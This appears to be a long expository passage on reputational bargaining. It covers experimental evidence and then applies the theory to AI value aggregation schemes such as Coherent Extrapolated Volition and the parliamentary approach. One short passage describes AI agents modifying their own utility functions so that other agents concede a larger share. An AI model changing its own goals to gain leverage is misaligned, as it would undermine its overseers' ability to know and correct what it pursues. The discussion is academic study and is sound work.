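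Three further treatments, none of which allowed walking out, help to check this explanation. Without robots, limiting students to demands of 50% or 70% made the greedy demand 15 percentage points more common, though only one of the two statistical tests found the change significant. With robots, the same limit raised it by 6 points, which could easily be chance. Limiting the possible demands therefore encouraged greedy demands less than adding a robot did.

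In the remaining treatment, students learned after each game whether their opponent had been a robot. This exposed anyone who had posed as one, but imitation hardly changed, so the chance to bluff without embarrassment doesn't seem to have mattered much. Heggedal and colleagues didn't ask students what they believed about their opponents, so the evidence for their explanation is indirect. If it is right, reputational bargaining may work best when everyone knows what form obstinacy takes, as they do in the theory.

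### How many people are really obstinate

Heggedal and colleagues estimate from the demands above two thirds that 10% to 13% of their students were obstinate by nature. These students kept making large demands in later games even though their opponents routinely rejected those demands.

That estimate may be too high. In the treatment with neither robots nor exit, only half of the students who opened by demanding more than two thirds demanded that much again on their next turn to propose. The rest were not obstinate types, and some may have misunderstood the game or made a high demand in case it was accepted.

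Older experiments also contain hints of natural obstinacy. In the ultimatum game, some people keep demanding more than 80% after they have had time to learn that this costs them money. In bargaining games where the amount shrinks each round, some people reject an offer and then propose a division that gives them even less. For example, if 100 shrinks to 70, someone who refuses 40 and then asks for half will get at most 35. A person who always insists on half would do this, but so would someone who resents an unequal offer.

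The students in the treatment with robots and no exit also settled faster than the theory suggests. Abreu and Gul's concession formula implies that two flexible people who both insisted on 70% under these conditions would take about four rounds to agree, on average, but pairs of students took 1.6. Four rounds is a rough benchmark because the formula assumes continuous time. Over half of the students opened with a smaller demand than the robots', which probably shortened the talks. Embrey and colleagues found more delay than the theory predicts in a contest where nobody could lower a demand, so whether the theory overestimates or underestimates delay may depend on the rules.

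Heggedal and colleagues gave each side the same 25% chance of being a robot. Their experiment therefore can't show whether appearing slightly more stubborn than the other side changes the division, or what happens when obstinacy is very rare.

### Walking out too often

The right to walk out shortened negotiations, as predicted. With robots present, it reduced the average delay in games between two students from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. These pairs agreed on the first offer in 63% of games, and the average demand in those agreements was 53%, the same as the prediction for two flexible people.

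In 18% of games, the student who received the first offer left immediately. Leaving gave the student a third of the total, so it was sensible when the other side demanded 70% and wouldn't accept less. But many students also left when the offer was worth more than a third. The average demand that led a student to leave was 65% with robots and 61% without them, and a student who accepted a demand of 61% would have received 39%.

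No belief about the opponent can make leaving more profitable than accepting, because accepting pays more even if the opponent is certainly obstinate. Moderate obstinacy doesn't explain leaving either, since someone who insists on half would keep refusing rather than leave with only a third.

Heggedal and colleagues attribute the exits to a dislike of getting less than the other person. Suppose Ana demands 60%, which leaves Ben with 40%, 20 points less than her. If each point of that gap bothers him more than a third as much as losing a point of his own share, he would rather leave, because then they each get a third. Leaving also punishes Ana, which some people may value in itself.

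These exits canceled the benefit of faster agreement, because each one destroyed a third of the remaining surplus. Students who had the option to exit lost an average of 11% of the surplus, which was not significantly different from the loss among students without that option. In the games that ended in agreement, the loss was only 2%. Compte and Jehiel correctly predicted imitation and delay, but they were wrong about efficiency because they assumed that people care only about their own payoffs.

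### When the obstinate demand is a fair one

Some people dislike unequal shares so much that they would rather have nothing than accept less than the other person, so they behave like obstinate types who demand half. Fanning and Kloosterman (2022), in *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, tested the one-sided version of the theory with such people in the obstinate role.

Earlier laboratory tests of the Coase conjecture had mostly contradicted it. In several, sellers charged higher prices when delay was less costly or when they had more chances to lower the price, the reverse of what Coase's argument implies. Fanning and Kloosterman suspected that private feelings about fairness had distorted these results. A seller might refuse to cut the price because a low price seemed unfair, and selfish sellers could copy that refusal. So they designed an experiment in which the two sides could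 be uncertain only about fairness.

The 2017 draft *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* describes sessions with 236 students at the University of Virginia. A proposer offered to divide 100 chips, and a responder stated the smallest number he or she would accept. If the offer was too low, the chips lost 5% of their value and the same proposer tried again, until an offer was high enough. Other students played an ultimatum game, with only one offer. In half the sessions, chips were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal division of the money gave the responder 75 chips.

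If everyone cared only about money, the proposer would get almost everything in both games. But if there is any chance that responders are fair-minded, the theory predicts nearly equal payoffs when the proposer can keep making offers and delay costs little. The table gives averages from the last five of the ten games that most students played.

| | Equal chip values, repeated offers | Equal chip values, one offer | Proposer's chips worth triple, repeated offers | Proposer's chips worth triple, one offer |
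|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer to responder | 46 | about 46 | 70 | 55 |
| Smallest acceptable first offer | 46 | 28 | 72 | 36 |
| Surplus kept | 92% | 82% | 95% | 80% |

The imitation is clearest in the second row. With equal chip values, 20% of responders in the ultimatum game insisted on at least half, but 57% did so on the first offer when more offers could follow. Most of these people probably refused because they expected a better offer, not because they were devoted to equality. Refusing usually did bring a better offer. The average rose from 42 chips to 46 after a refusal, or from 64 to 69 when the proposer's chips were worth triple.

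Proposers took time to learn this. When their chips were worth triple, their average opening offer rose from 47 chips in the first game to 71 in the last. Responders already held out for 60 in the first game. In the last five games, 76% of agreements gave the responder exactly 75 chips.

Fanning and Kloosterman regard this as strong support for the reasoning that Abreu and Gul built on. But responders didn't calculate quite as the theory assumes. A selfish responder should take 48 chips now rather than wait for 50 that will be worth 5% less, yet many refused anything below 50. Fanning and Kloosterman suggest that these responders were following a rule of thumb.

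The experiment also doesn't show how rare obstinate people can be and still influence a proposer. If one responder in five insists on half even in an ultimatum game, a proposer has good reason to take obstinacy seriously. According to Myerson's theorem, one in a thousand would be enough if offers were frequent, but that is much harder to believe of real people. The experiment also tested only a demand for half, which most people consider reasonable, so it doesn't show that a responder could have won 80% of the money by the same method.

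### Focal divisions and last-minute deals

Sometimes two demands both seem fair. In a 1979 experiment, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf gave pairs of subjects 12 minutes to divide a set of lottery tickets while exchanging proposals and messages. Someone who got 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a prize. If a pair couldn't agree, neither won anything.

Nash's rule predicts an even split of the lottery tickets even if one prize is three times the other, because changing the size of a prize only changes the scale of that player's utility. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that subjects did agree on nearly equal numbers of tickets when each knew only their own prize. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize tended to get more tickets.

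Agreements in the unequal games clustered around two divisions. One gave both players the same chance of winning, and the other gave the player with the smaller prize a 75% chance, so that both expected the same amount of money. Each player could therefore make a self-serving demand that sounded fair. If the player with the larger prize insists on 50% and the other insists on 75%, the demands are incompatible and a contest follows. When the prizes were equal, both principles implied an even split of the tickets, and subjects always chose it.

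Most agreements in the unequal games came close to the deadline, and some pairs never agreed. Fanning's deadline model predicts both, but self-serving judgments of fairness could also produce long disputes without anyone pretending to be obstinate.

How subjects reached agreement fits the theory less well. Abreu and Gul's model rules out haggling, but Fanning and Wolitzky note that small changes in subjects' demands did not lead to immediate agreement. The model could include obstinate people who soften their demands over time, so that a small concession would no longer prove that someone is flexible. But like Wolitzky's soft types, these people could make the division harder to predict.

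Not every argument for a larger share worked. In a later experiment, Roth, Malouf and J. Keith Murnighan expressed the prizes in chips and told both players how many chips were at stake, but not what the other's chips were worth. A player with fewer chips could have argued for more lottery tickets, just as a player with less money could, but players tended to split the tickets evenly. They apparently didn't think an equal number of chips was worth insisting on. In the theory, obstinate types can demand any share, but these results suggest that only some demands are believable.

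Roth and Murnighan then used prizes of $20 and $5 and varied what each player knew. The difference in prizes generally affected the division only when the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes. Pairs more often failed to agree when they were unsure what the other side knew. This resembles Heggedal and colleagues' finding that imitation required a shared idea of obstinacy.

Roth and Schoumaker offer a different account of bargaining reputations, based on expectations. Suppose a player has bargained many times and always obtained 80%, without knowing that the opponents were working for the experimenter. A new opponent who knows this history and has one chance to write down a demand takes a risk by asking for more than 20%. In Roth and Schoumaker's experiment, bargainers with different expectations obtained different payoffs from the same game.

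The person in this example may be entirely flexible. He asks for 80% because he expects to get it, and would presumably ask for less after enough refusals. Success can therefore give someone a strong bargaining position even if nobody suspects him of obstinacy. In most real negotiations, an observer would find it hard to tell which kind of strength produced a record of large settlements.

### Beyond the student laboratory

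In 2020, Fanning and Wolitzky called applying these models to field data "a wide open area." The data on eBay negotiations and strikes discussed earlier don't show what each side believed about the other's obstinacy.

Fanning and Kloosterman point to suggestive evidence from TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. Zoe Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson found that when one employer hired several people for the same work in the same place, the lower-paid workers often renegotiated, and those who did got exactly the wage of the highest-paid worker. An employer who fears that a worker will refuse unequal pay might give in at once, as the Coase conjecture predicts. But an employer might also raise the wage because they agree that equal pay is fair, and wage data alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

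Researchers have also begun to study bargaining between language models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines supply-chain deals in which the agents have private information, which is a different problem from obstinacy. It cites earlier work in which language-model agents were more eager to agree than people were, which wasted less of the surplus but could make the division more unequal. An obstinate opponent could find such an agent easy to exploit, but testing this would require pairing the two and varying how likely the agent thinks it is that its opponent is obstinate.

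## Which assumptions hold when an AI bargains over idealized values

*Value bargaining* means setting an AI's objectives through a negotiation, real or computed, among different people's *idealized values*. These are what people would want if they were better informed, had reflected more and knew themselves better. A flexible bargainer gains by acting stubborn only if the other side can't tell that it is an act. That condition could fail if an AI worked out for itself what each person wants and combined the results.

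### Coherent extrapolated volition

In one such proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they would like to be.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he would ask for box B if he knew more. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. It therefore leaves the killing out of his idealized values, whatever he says about it. Yudkowsky imagined that the AI might have a complete readout of Fred's brain or only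 an approximate model of his mind.

Different people's idealized values may still conflict. Yudkowsky's AI acts only where those values largely agree. It considers how strongly people hold a wish as well as how many share it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it calls a programmer or shuts itself down. Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing one person's wishes against another's.

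In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky turned to a procedure from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty* (2009). Bostrom had suggested it for a different problem, how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates trade support before they vote. If someone thinks utilitarianism has a 10% chance of being right and egoism 90%, the utilitarian delegates can give way on most questions to win the few they care about most. The person might then live selfishly but give some income to research on existential risks.

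In the AI version, the delegates represent people. A small group that cares intensely about animals could protect them by concentrating its influence on that question, as long as most other people don't care much about it.

Bostrom's delegates bargain as if the decision will be a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates don't know this. If they did, a bloc with 51% of the votes could ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer to hold a real lottery. In both versions, delegates who fail to reach a deal will each vote for their own favorite outcome, so their fallback is a *random dictator*, with each delegate equally likely to decide everything.

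### Two separate negotiations

Before an AI could compute such a bargain, people would have to agree to build it that way and settle whose values count, how much weight each person gets and what happens if no agreement is possible. The theory of reputational bargaining fits this ordinary human negotiation much better than it fits the AI's computation.

| Part of the model | Dispute over the charter | Computed bargain |
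|---|---|---|
| Hidden types | Nobody knows who would really refuse | The AI reads everyone's values |
| Costly delay | Benefits come later, and a rival may finish first | Little or none |
| Demand | A charter that gives one side more weight | The outcome that a person's values favor |
| Concession | Accepting another side's charter | None, because the AI applies a rule |
| Fallback outcome | No joint project, and perhaps a race or a conflict | Whatever the charter specifies |

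A commenter on the Arbital entry imagined such a dispute. One person wants equal weight for everyone alive, a rich person wants weight to follow current influence, and someone with many children wants to count future generations. The commenter doubted that any of these rules is obvious enough to end the argument. Equal weight would also reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and the project may need their cooperation. Any of them could threaten to withhold it, and the others would have to guess who was bluffing.

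Delay could defeat Yudkowsky's 2004 plan, which would succeed only if its builders finished before somebody else released a less careful AI. That risk resembles the random deadline in Fanning's model, so patience would matter less. But the parties to a charter can revise their demands, and in Kambe's model this makes small differences in apparent stubbornness much less important. The voting rule also matters, since it may let the others go ahead without a stubborn party.

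Yudkowsky hoped to make agreement easier by having people settle on a procedure before anyone knows what it will recommend. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron would each object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, but they might both accept an AI that weighs the evidence. Similarly, Alice will find it hard to persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's idealized values rather than Bob's while nobody knows what either set of values will be. This uncertainty gives people less to be stubborn about, but rich people can already see that giving everyone's values equal weight would be a loss for them.

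The computation also has to be final. If the project's sponsors could see the AI's answer and ask for changes, the answer would only be an opening offer, and bluffing would be useful again. The Arbital entry considers letting one volunteer see the result and send back a single signal to proceed or stop.

It also describes a more elaborate check in which the AI works out the idealized values of the project's contributors and uses them only for a yes-or-no vote on the plan for humanity. If the vote fails, the AI makes a second plan, leaving out any part of a person's values that would disregard everyone else if it had the power. If that plan fails too, the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky would have the AI remove any worries about the vote from the idealized people it models, so that they can't change their wishes to influence the result.

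Pretending to be obstinate does not work when the AI computes the bargain. If Ana would settle for a share of 0.4, the AI knows it, and her reputation for obstinacy is zero however firmly she talks. Only values she really has can affect her share. Similarly, in evolutionary models, toughness that others can see can benefit its holder even when hidden toughness does not.

How far this holds depends on how accurately the AI reads minds. Suppose 1% of people are obstinate and the AI classifies each person correctly 95% of the time. Only 16% of the people it classifies as obstinate would be obstinate. If it corrected its errors using people's statements or past behavior, flexible people would again have a reason to act obstinate. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to model how people would influence one another as they matured. If the simulated people had to bargain without seeing each other's values,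 their types would again be hidden and they could bluff too.

### Real obstinacy under Nash's rule

Once the AI knows everyone's values, the payoff to obstinacy depends on the rule for combining them. Nash's rule is a natural candidate because it doesn't require the AI to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. The following example is an original illustration, not a result from the literature.

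Ana and Ben are dividing one unit, and the fallback outcome is worth zero to both. Ben values every share at its size. Ana does the same for shares of 0.7 or more, but anything less is worth nothing to her. If the AI has to choose a definite division, Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives Ana exactly 0.7. If her share x is below 0.7, her gain is zero, so the product is zero. Above 0.7, the product x(1 − x) shrinks as x grows. If Ana valued every share at its size, as Ben does, she would get only 0.5.

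But Nash's theory includes lotteries. Nash constructed the utility scale from people's preferences among gambles, so two bargainers can agree on a gamble as well as on a definite division. The AI could give Ana 0.7 with probability 5/7 and otherwise give Ben everything. Her expected share is 0.7 × 5/7, or 0.5, and Ben's is also 0.5. The product of their gains rises from 0.21 to 0.25, the highest possible, and Ana gains nothing from her obstinacy. Since she considers 0.5 as worthless as zero, she is no worse off if Ben takes the whole unit when she loses.

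Obstinacy pays under this rule only if Ana thinks that too small a share is *worse* than no deal. She might believe, for example, that a compromised future would be a disgrace. Let L be the size of that loss, on the scale where the whole unit is worth 1 to her. Starting from a certain 0.7, suppose the AI moves a small probability p to the outcome where Ben gets everything. Ben gains 0.7p on top of his 0.3, while Ana loses (0.7 + L)p from her 0.7. The product of the gains falls if her proportional loss is at least as large as his proportional gain:

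(0.7 + L)/0.7 ≥ 0.7/0.3, so L ≥ 0.93.

| Ana's loss from any share below 0.7 | Probability that she gets 0.7 | Her expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.65 |
| 0.93 or more | 100% | 0.70 |

A higher minimum requires a much stronger aversion. If Ana insisted on 0.6, a loss of 0.3 would be enough to secure it, but securing 0.9 would take a loss of at least 7.2.

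Two people can still deadlock when the AI can read their minds. Suppose Ben also insists on 0.7, and both count anything less as a loss of 1. No division satisfies both, and a coin toss for the whole unit is no better than the fallback, because each would gain 1 or lose 1 with equal probability. The AI would find this out immediately, so the two would at least avoid the war of attrition.

Other rules can favor uncompromising values far more. An AI might add up everyone's utilities after rescaling them so that each person's have the same variance across all possible outcomes. Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered this the most promising way to give different moral theories equal influence. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg (2025) applies this method to people and imagines a man, also called Bob, who rates one outcome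 as high as possible and all others as low as possible.

If there are N possible outcomes, Bob's ratings have a standard deviation of about 1/√N. Rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 stretches the gap between his favorite and everything else to about √N, which is 1,000 for a million outcomes. For an ordinary person whose ratings are spread evenly, the rescaled gap between best and worst is only about 3.5. Bob could therefore outvote 288 such people who all considered his favorite the worst outcome, and with 10²¹ outcomes he could outvote everyone on Earth.

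Under Nash's rule with lotteries, Bob would do much worse. If the other n − 1 people in the group agreed on what they wanted and considered his favorite outcome no worse than the fallback, he would get that outcome with probability 1/n.

### Exaggerated preferences

An AI that couldn't read people's values would have to ask about them, and people might exaggerate. Economists study this problem as a *distortion game*, in which each person reports a utility function and a bargaining rule is then applied to the reports.

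Nash's rule gives less to people who dislike risk. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing one unit. Ana values a share x at √x, so the first part matters most to her, while Ben values every part equally. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their values, √x(1 − x), which gives Ana one third. If she claimed to value every part equally too, she would get half.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) describes the general result that Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian published in 1979. When people divide a single good and nobody may claim to enjoy risk, each does best by reporting no dislike of risk, whatever anyone else reports. Everyone then claims to value each part of the good equally, and they split it evenly. The misreporting helps whoever actually dislikes risk more.

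This result does not cover the obstinate Ana with a minimum of 0.7. If any smaller share is worthless to her, she prefers a gamble on the whole unit to a certain half, and players in Crawford and Varian's game may not report such a preference. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, lifts that restriction, arguing that people willing to lie about their utility have no reason to tell only lies that make them look cautious about risk. If the players claim too much for both reports to be satisfied, a coin toss decides who gets the whole unit.

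Without the restriction, many outcomes are possible. In an example like the one with √x, the cautious person can end up with anything from a quarter to a half. The lower limit is a quarter because that is worth √0.25, or one half, to this person, the same as a coin toss for the whole unit. The first person to commit to a report chooses the outcome, so Schelling's tactic of binding oneself becomes useful again. But if neither person really minds risk, both can insist on a coin toss that is worth half the unit to them, and an even split is the only agreement left. A lottery limited obstinate Ana's share in the same way.

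When there are several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the game can still have a reasonable outcome. If both people had the same budget and bought what they truly want at prices that match supply and demand, with neither buying more than exists, any division that could result would also be an equilibrium of the distortion game under Nash's rule and several others. Exaggeration therefore need not favor either side, although Gómez notes that Sobel also found equilibria of a different kind.

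An AI's objectives would partly concern *public goods*, which everyone gets in the same amount. A surviving forest, for example, survives even for people who don't care about it. Kıbrıs extends Sobel's result to public goods and to more than two people, with each person facing an individual price for the public good. But the game may have other, worse equilibria, which Kıbrıs rules out only under two conditions. People must report utilities in which each extra unit is worth as much as the last, and they must truly prefer having at least a little of everything to having none of something, however much they would get of the rest. Someone who cares about only one thing doesn't meet the second condition, and without it, even two people can end up with an outcome that wastes some of the possible gains under some bargaining rules.

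Reading values directly would prevent false reports, but Nash's rule would still give the larger share to a person who actually became less cautious or came to see a small share as a disgrace.

### The random-dictator fallback

In the examples so far, failure to agree left everyone with nothing. The parliament instead falls back on a random dictator, and Cederborg (2023) pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* how much power this gives to people who want to hurt others. Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. If there is no deal, their delegates will vote for that punishment. The other delegates think it has a real chance of winning, so they agree to a lesser one.

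Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital and gave a numerical example. Suppose 1% of people are spoilers who would like to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary person and nothing at all is worth 0, the random-dictator fallback is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

An ordinary person's delegate would therefore rather accept a future worth nothing than risk the fallback, so the spoilers could demand that the AI use all resources as they wish. If hell were only ten times as bad as a good future is good, the fallback would be worth 0.89 and the spoilers could demand very little. If hell were a thousand times as bad, the fallback would be worth −9.01, and ordinary people's delegates would even agree to considerable suffering to avoid it.

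These figures are the most that spoilers could demand. Their actual share depends on how the delegates divide the gains from avoiding the fallback. Suppose the delegates follow Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of every person's gains, and the spoilers value control of all resources as highly as they value hell. In Yudkowsky's example, the spoilers would then get only about 2% of the resources. They would get 11% if hell were a thousand times as bad as a good future is good, and everything if it were about 10,000 times as bad. The 2% share is less alarming, but Cederborg's argument doesn't depend on a particular ratio, since a sufficiently clever AI could probably think of something far worse than any punishment people can imagine.

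The spoilers' power comes from how much everyone else would lose without a deal, not from refusing to concede. Cederborg's fanatics are flexible bargainers who give up a small chance of the worst punishment in return for a large chance of a milder one. Someone who insisted on turning the whole world into a nature reserve, but wished nobody harm, would have much less influence. If 1% of people felt this way and everyone else considered the reserve worth nothing, the fallback would still be worth 0.99 to everyone else. The power of Nash's threats also depends on what the other side would lose, though the fanatics have not chosen their threat for effect.

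Whether Ana's inflexible values help or hurt her depends on the fallback. Suppose she counts any share below 0.7 as a loss of 1. If the fallback is nothing, Nash's rule gives her 0.7. If the fallback is a coin toss in which she or Ben takes the whole unit, she dreads losing it, while Ben doesn't mind the gamble. The best lottery under Nash's rule then gives her 0.7 with probability 65% and Ben everything otherwise. Her expected share falls to 0.46, slightly less than if she were flexible.

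Replacing the random dictator with a fallback in which the AI does nothing would therefore remove the spoilers' advantage but make refusal powerful again. Cederborg observes that if a majority vote replaced the lottery, 51% of people who mildly preferred to see the other 49% suffer could have their way.

Another suggestion is to keep the random dictator but allow the delegates to choose only among plans that make nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that no such plan exists, because whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, will leave someone among billions of people worse off. That may be too pessimistic, since some fanatics might accept compensation for leaving heretics alone, just as people who despise each other still trade. But a single fanatic who refused on principle would rule out every plan.

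Cederborg proposes letting each person control which preferences about them the AI adopts. The AI would adopt a preference about Steve only if the preference expressed concern for his well-being or he approved of it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten him. It would be difficult to decide which preferences are about Steve, because many wishes about the world affect him without mentioning him.

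### Whether such values would survive idealization

Cruel and uncompromising preferences might also disappear if people knew more and understood themselves better. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred would no longer want to kill Steve if he looked honestly at his motives. Someone who wants heretics to suffer may want this because of a false belief about the universe or anger they would rather not feel.

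Cederborg's thought experiment assumes that at least some fanatics would keep their views, because they regard punishment as a moral duty and learning more facts might not change their minds. If idealization changed the minds of 99% of spoilers, their share of the population would fall from 1% to 0.01%. Hell would then have to be about 10,000 times as bad as a good future is good, instead of about 100 times, to make the fallback worthless to ordinary people. Idealization would therefore weaken the spoilers, but a harsh enough threat could make up for their smaller numbers. Yudkowsky did not count on idealization to make everyone kind either, since the contributors' vote is meant for a case in which 90% of people would still be willing to create artificial people and hurt them.

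Ana's minimum of 0.7 might be just as hard to predict. Yudkowsky's AI would check whether she wants that demand to count among her values. If she insists on 0.7 out of habit or pride, she might not. If she considers anything less a betrayal of her principles, reflection could make her more certain. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal gives extra weight to wishes that rest on a settled philosophy.

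## Cultivating uncompromising values before the bargain

If an AI gave a larger share to people who can't accept a small one, some people might try to become like that. Novikov (2022) raised this problem in *Humanity as an entity* for any AI that combines people's values. Groups might change themselves to care intensely about one issue in order to influence the AI.

A *cultivated commitment* is an uncompromising value that someone deliberately acquires because it may win them a larger share. A mind-reading AI would expose a bluff, but someone who has cultivated a commitment actually holds the value.

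Uncompromising values may be difficult to acquire. Baumann (2018), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests that people may find it hard to change their own goals deliberately, and that advanced AI systems are more likely to succeed. But people can join a strict community, take vows or raise their children in a creed.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a close precedent in which AI systems change their own goals. Two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one would suffer enormously from getting less than $80, the other will probably let it have the $80. If both would suffer this way, they can't agree and neither gets anything.

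### When commitment pays

The following model is an original illustration, not a result from the literature. Before the AI examines their values, Ana and Ben each decide whether to stay flexible or to cultivate a commitment to a share α greater than half. The AI then sees exactly whether each person is flexible or committed. If both are flexible, each gets half. If only one is committed, that person gets α and the other gets 1 − α. If both are committed, each gets the fallback outcome, d.

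The model assumes that a commitment is strong enough to secure all of α. Under Nash's rule with lotteries, Ana therefore has to regard a smaller share as much worse than no deal, not just worthless.

Suppose that d is zero and Ana thinks Ben will be committed with probability p. If she commits, she expects (1 − p)α. If she stays flexible, she expects (1 − p)/2 + p(1 − α). Committing is better as long as

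p < 2α − 1.

For a demand of 0.7, Ana does better by committing only if she puts the chance that Ben is committed below 40%. If she puts it at 10%, she expects 0.63 from committing and 0.48 from staying flexible. If she puts it at 60%, she expects 0.28 from committing and 0.38 from staying flexible, so she should stay flexible.

When neither person can see what the other is doing, each commits with probability 40% in one equilibrium. In the 16% of cases where both commit, they get nothing. Each person's expected payoff is 0.42, compared with 0.5 if commitment were impossible. The proportions of committed and flexible people are the same as those of greedy and modest people in the earlier illustration of Abreu and Sethi's theory. In two other equilibria, one person commits and gets 0.7 of the unit, while the other expects this, stays flexible and gets 0.3.

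Ana could instead commit to exactly half, as a defense. If at least 29% of the people she might face did this and the rest were flexible, committing to 0.7 would no longer be worthwhile. But nobody has a selfish reason to commit to half, since a flexible person does at least as well against every opponent.

The model also fixes the size of the demand, which may exaggerate the risk of a clash. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta studies bargainers who become committed because backing down is costly, and whose power to commit depends on what they demand. Bargainers who know each other well agree immediately. As the cost of backing down becomes very high, Dutta's model predicts a single division, the Kalai solution, which fixes the ratio between the two sides' gains. Stronger commitments therefore need not cause more clashes if both sides can adjust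 their demands to each other.

### A better fallback can make things worse

Suppose the AI's designers try to protect people from deadlock by making the fallback more generous. As long as d is less than 1 − α, a flexible person would still rather give in than take the fallback, and committing pays when

p < (α − ½)/(½ − d).

A larger d raises this threshold, because two committed people lose less when they clash. The next table shows the equilibrium in which both choose independently and each demands 0.7.

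| Fallback for each person | Chance that each commits | Chance of impasse | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 25% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 44% | 0.37 |
| 0.29 | 95% | 91% | 0.31 |
| 0.31 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

Raising the fallback's value up to 0.3 leaves both people worse off, because they end up in the fallback more often. Above 0.3, a flexible Ben refuses Ana's demand, so committing gets her 0.31 instead of half. Greedy bluffs similarly fail against outside options in Compte and Jehiel's model.

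Like an outside option, a fallback doesn't rule out more moderate demands. With a fallback of 0.31, if each person could commit to demanding 0.6, each would do so with probability 53% and expect 0.45. But a generous fallback limits the loss. If it were worth 0.45 to each person, neither could expect less, so at most a tenth of the surplus would be at risk.

A coin toss for the whole unit is worth 0.5 to a flexible person, who would then never accept less than half. This would remove the incentive to commit, but it would also give power to people who want to hurt others, which is Cederborg's objection to a random dictator.

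### Whether the commitment survives idealization

The AI would act on idealized values, and a commitment that Ana acquired to gain an advantage might not survive reflection. We write s for the probability that it does. We again use a demand of 0.7 and a fallback of zero, and assume that an attempt does not itself reduce her payoff and leaves her flexible if it fails.

If s is 20%, everyone tries, because even then Ana faces a committed Ben only 20% of the time, below the 40% threshold. Both commitments survive 4% of the time, and each person expects 0.48. Whenever s is below the threshold, the chance of an impasse is s² and each person expects (1 − s²)/2.

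Above the threshold, idealization doesn't reduce the share of people who end up committed. If 80% of commitments survive, half of the people try, and if only 50% survive, four fifths try, so 40% end up committed either way. A filter that weeds out half of all cultivated commitments may therefore only make more people attempt them.

A low survival rate also makes the attempt less valuable. When s is 20%, the attempt raises Ana's expected share by only 0.02 if everybody else is trying, and by only 0.04 if nobody else is. The effort of remaking one's values, and the harm to friendships or peace of mind, could easily outweigh that gain.

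Some firmly held values have given way under pressure. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of polygamy in the Mormon Church. The church had treated polygamy as a defining practice, but the US government pressed the church to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Private reflection is different, though, because nobody is applying pressure.

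Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people may disagree about how to idealize their values. They have to decide which arguments should persuade them, how much their first intuitions should count, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. If the AI respects these choices, Ana can cultivate a distrust of reflection along with her commitment. She would then want her values idealized very little, and s could be close to 100%.

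Novikov proposes that the AI consult people's values about this problem too. He thinks people would want an AI to respond only to genuine changes in human values, not to "adversarial modification", though he admits that "genuine" is very hard to define. A convert who joined a movement for its political influence may believe in it completely by the time the AI examines her, and may consider the change the best thing that ever happened to her.

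### Winning for somebody else's values

If Ana wins 0.7 by changing her values, she may no longer want what she wanted before. Miller and colleagues note that an agent judges a change of goals by the goals it has now. An AI that wants paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which usually means keeping its goal. It should switch only if it expects the change to serve its present goal better, which generally requires other agents to notice the change and treat it better as a result.

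To put this into the model, let v be how much Ana's original values count each unit her changed self wins, compared with a unit she would have won unchanged. Against a flexible Ben, she gets ½ if she stays as she is, and the change is worth vα to her original values. It pays only if

v > 1/(2α).

For a demand of 0.7, more than 71% of what her changed self wins must count by her original values. The threshold is 83% for a demand of 0.6 and 56% for 0.9.

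Novikov's example often fails this test. Suppose Ana cares equally about forests and medical research, and thinks spending a share entirely on forests is 60% as good as dividing it between the two. If she becomes single-minded about forests and wins 0.7, that is worth 0.42 by her original values. She would have done better by staying flexible and taking half, which is worth 0.5.

The requirement is stricter if Ben might also be committed. If the chance of that is 20%, v has to exceed 82%, and if it is 40%, even a perfect match leaves Ana no better off. The objection also implies that impasses are rarer. When v is 90% for both people, each commits with probability 30% instead of 40%, so the chance of an impasse falls from 16% to 9%. When v is 80%, the chance of an impasse falls to 3%.

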